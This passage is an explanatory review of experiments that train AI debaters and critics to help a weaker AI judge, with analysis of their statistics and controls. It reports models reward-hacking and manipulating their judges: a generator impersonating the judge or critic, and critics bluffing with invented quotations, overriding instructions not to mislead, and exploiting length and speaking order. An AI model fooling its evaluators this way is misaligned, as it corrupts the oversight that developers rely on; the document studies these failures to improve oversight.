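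Even light pressure of this kind sways people. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one side of a debate using padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they read first. They regenerated a rewrite unless at least one of six AI judges moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Human verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although no single technique had a significant effect.

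The damage from such habits depends on the debate format. When copies of one model defend opposing answers, tricks that work equally well for both sides cancel out, as self-preference does. They may not cancel out when one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, because the two models learn different tricks.

### Self-play on QuALITY

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY passages hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's. The debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, and he found no clear link between a debater's strength and the judge's accuracy, so the gain probably came from training the judge.

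In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the debaters against a fixed judge, their tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. The debater, a small open model called Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then trained on debates against itself.

1. The program picks a question and makes one of the two debaters the target.
2. The target writes two versions of its speech in each of the two rounds, so the debate splits into two branches and then four.
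3. The judge reads all four transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's answer each time.
4. A second-round speech gets the confidence from its own transcript as its score. A first-round speech gets the average from the two transcripts that contain it.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely.

The last step uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts. The standard version treats the better text as the certain winner. Arnesen and colleagues instead set a target probability from the two scores, *C*₁ and *C*₂:

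target probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(*C*₁ − *C*₂)</sup>)

If the judge's confidence is 80% after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is 80%. If the judge's confidence is 61% and 60%, the target is only 52%, so the debater learns little from a difference that may be noise.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the trained debater than with the starting version. The debaters never saw the correct answers during this stage. The judge saw the debaters in random order, so position bias shouldn't have caused the gain.

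The reported p-value, below 0.000001, can't come from one verdict per question at the start and end of training. The four-point gain is about 17 questions. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test would give p ≈ 0.000015. The calculation must use more data, perhaps from repeated debates or from versions of the model saved during training. If it treats verdicts on the same question as independent, it overstates the certainty.

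### The level of accuracy and its trend

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with all three kinds of assigned consultancy. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over the saved versions. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the debater, before self-play, chose to defend the correct answer.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
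| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy is 9 points higher with debate than with single consultancy, but double consultancy closes 7 points of that gap, 4 by counting both cases and 3 by letting the judge compare them side by side. The remaining 2 points come almost entirely from the harder questions, of which there were only about 150. Debate's accuracy advantage over a fair baseline is therefore small and uncertain.

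Judge accuracy rose as debaters trained, but it showed no clear upward trend under any version of consultancy, even though consultants also learned to persuade the judge. If that difference continued with stronger models, a 2-point lead for debate could grow.

As with human judges on the science claims, finding a significant result for debate and a non-significant one for consultancy doesn't establish a difference between them. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to give only one speech, accuracy under single and ensembled consultancy did rise with the consultants' skill, though not significantly (p > 0.15).

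Judges were as accurate in one-round debates, with debaters trained for that format, as in two-round debates. The rebuttals added no measurable accuracy, so any real advantage over double consultancy probably comes from what the debaters learned in training.

The debaters mostly learned to quote more. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting version's. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though this change was barely statistically significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. More quoting should raise accuracy only if the correct side has better passages to quote.

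The debaters' new habits also worked on a judge they hadn't trained against. Across the saved versions, win rates with the tuned judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge. The debaters' result is encouraging, but both judges were OpenAI models, so the debaters may have learned to exploit biases that the two share.

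### A critic trained against a weaker judge

On QuALITY, the experimenter assigns the debaters' answers, so only the judge's accuracy can be measured. In practice, developers would use debate to train a model that gives better answers by itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured both the judge's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study of nine tasks.

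In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking happens when the model being trained learns to earn that reward without doing the task better. To measure it, Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train, as the judge.

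In the debate version, one copy of the model (the generator) writes a solution, and another copy (the critic) argues against it. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles train the same model, and only the generator's first answer matters after training.

The baseline is the same generator without a critic. This closely resembles the trained open consultancy that Fabien Roger proposed, which the earlier experiments didn't include.

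The generator's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic. A third version, which rewarded the generator for matching the known answer, reached 77.3% and serves as a rough ceiling. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage is imprecise. The published error margins imply a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.5 points for debate's lead and roughly 17% to 79% for the share recovered. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, so the true intervals are wider. The figures also come from only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with known answers.

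#### How well the judge held up

The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's reward kept rising while the generator's accuracy fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell steadily. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

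The change in the generator's accuracy can't explain much of the baseline's decline. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, raising the share of right answers from 66% to 75% would lower its Matthews correlation only from 0.53 to 0.52.

The baseline generator had learned to manipulate the judge. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments as if it were the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The generator in the debate runs didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

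Debate avoided the decline in judge accuracy that the baseline caused, which is not quite the same as training making judges more accurate.

#### Differences in the training settings

Two settings could make debate look more stable than it is. To keep the two roles from destabilising each other, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate and trained the generator's solutions on only about half of each batch. Both settings slow the generator's training, so it will also take longer to learn to fool the judge. If it learned at a quarter of the baseline's speed, impersonation would reach 90% only after the run had ended.

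Slower learning probably doesn't fully explain the stability of debate training. The debate generator's accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, so it wasn't still climbing slowly towards a later decline. Some early debate runs went badly, including those without word limits, but the three main baseline runs differed only in their random seeds. Another baseline run with the lower learning rate and half as many solutions per batch would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

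The benefit also doesn't seem to come simply from giving the judge a second text. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of the generator's solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The generator learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline. Both solutions could contain the same mistake, though, so the test is only a rough counterpart to double consultancy.

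### Critics without word limits

Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques in their first debate runs. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and soon won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that is also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The collapse happens because the generator can learn only when right solutions receive more reward than wrong ones. If a long critique turns all eight votes against every solution, they all receive zero reward and the generator has nothing to learn from.

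Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and deducted reward in proportion to the excess, but left the critic's hidden reasoning unrestricted. Training was stable at all three limits, and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy held up.

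The paper attributes the critic's early dominance to verbosity bias. That is plausible, but a longer critique can also contain more accusations. The critic also always spoke last, and order swapping can't correct for that in this format. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic's main advantage is that it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already read. Padding a short critique without adding claims would measure the effect of length alone.

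The word limit applies to critiques and rebuttals but not to the generator's solution, so it works more like a handicap on the critic than like the length matching described earlier. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

As in the navigator example, a tight length limit hurts whoever needs more words to explain a point. Kenton and colleagues found that the limits kept critics from expressing arguments with enough nuance and clarity, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge may miss subtle errors as a result.

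Instructions didn't restrain the critic either. One prompt included instructions to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training, but its reward for winning overrode these instructions. By the end it rarely conceded and behaved much like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against the solution.

#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The judge still stayed more reliable with debate than with the baseline, and letting the generator answer the critique helped further. With this rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

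This is one of the few results in which a later round clearly helps, though a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. The rebuttal also gives the generator the last word, which removes one of the critic's advantages, so the result doesn't show that the judge learned from the rebuttal's content.

Elasky and colleagues found that untrained debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Here the model began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems and overtook it during training, so training may create the advantage that debate needs. In a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic trained on known answers learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. This suggests that recognising a wrong solution is easier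 than convincing a weak judge that it is wrong.

### Better answers from a misled judge

At about the same time, another group trained a generator and a critic on mathematics and got a different result, which Kenton and colleagues describe as higher accuracy but worse reward hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B. The generator ended up more accurate with debate than without a critic when the judge was the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the protocols gave similar results with a stronger judge.

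As training went on, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the generator and then reversed itself in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

A model can improve while its judge gets worse. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the generator is right 80% of the time.

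| Stage of training | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 50% | 82% | 40 points |
| End | 40% | 5% | 51% | 35 points |

The judge's accuracy falls by 31 points because it rejects most of the right solutions. But right solutions still receive a much higher reward than wrong ones on average, so the generator's incentive to be right is almost as strong as before. In a 2026 study of debate, the research group Arcadia Alignment also makes the general point that the judge's signal, like any imperfect source of reward, only has to be informative on average.

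A gain in judge accuracy is therefore not evidence of a gain in the trained model's accuracy, or vice versa. A misled judge is harmless only while the difference in reward persists, and it evidently did not persist in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

The second mathematics experiment also had a looser length limit. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words, nearly four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed in their main runs. The looser limit evidently didn't stop the critic from exploiting the judge. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led the other group to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. The result also comes from one run per protocol, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

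Training can also fail to produce useful debates. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two Llama models on QuALITY in a different format, where one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that small scale isn't the only cause, but their models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

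### Selection instead of training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, which takes fewer resources, as a substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker Qwen model judged every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then calculate which solution would win if the proposer, the critic or both chose their most successful text from a random sample of their drafts.

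Larger samples favour the solutions the judge prefers more strongly. With a pool of 50 solutions, a single random draw is the judge's favourite 2% of the time. The best of 10 draws (with replacement) is the judge's favourite 18% of the time, since 1 − (49/50)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18. If the judge's favourite is often wrong, more draws lower the proposer's accuracy.

On programming problems and formal proofs, when there was no critic, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed the effect on both tasks. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. The main tests covered only 28 problems, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

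Arcadia Alignment also let the proposer in the baseline think for longer, so that it used as many tokens as the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs. The matching controls for computation but doesn't test whether the judge favours longer critiques.

The judge also scores each solution only once when there is no critic, whereas with an ordinary critic the score is an average over 50 critiques, which cancels much of the random error. In a follow-up analysis in the comments, this averaging had a large effect and choosing harsher critiques generally had very little. Part of the critic's apparent benefit may therefore come from extra votes. In one check on programming problems, where the judge could reason before answering and voted eight times on each transcript, the baseline improved but debate stayed ahead.

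The table compares the controls in the four main experiments.

| Experiment | Baseline | Speaking order | Control for length or computation | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Single, ensembled and double consultancy | Random | Two speeches for each side | Judge's |
| Kenton and colleagues | Generator trained without a critic | Critic last, or generator last with a rebuttal | Critiques of at most 50 to 150 words | Generator's and judge's |
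| The Qwen experiment | Generator trained without a critic | Critic last | At most 768 tokens per turn | Generator's and judge's |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer selected without a critic | Critic last, or proposer last with a rebuttal | Extra thinking for the baseline | Proposer's |

Only Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order or gave the judge two opposing one-sided cases as a baseline. The other three studies tested whether the model itself gives better answers, which is a more practical question, but their formats leave more room for the last speaker to exploit the judge.

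Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did about as well as an optimised one, while in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. One possible reason is that selection can only choose among drafts the model already writes, whereas a generator in training can develop new ways to fool the judge, which a frozen critic may fail to expose. Carro and colleagues describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.
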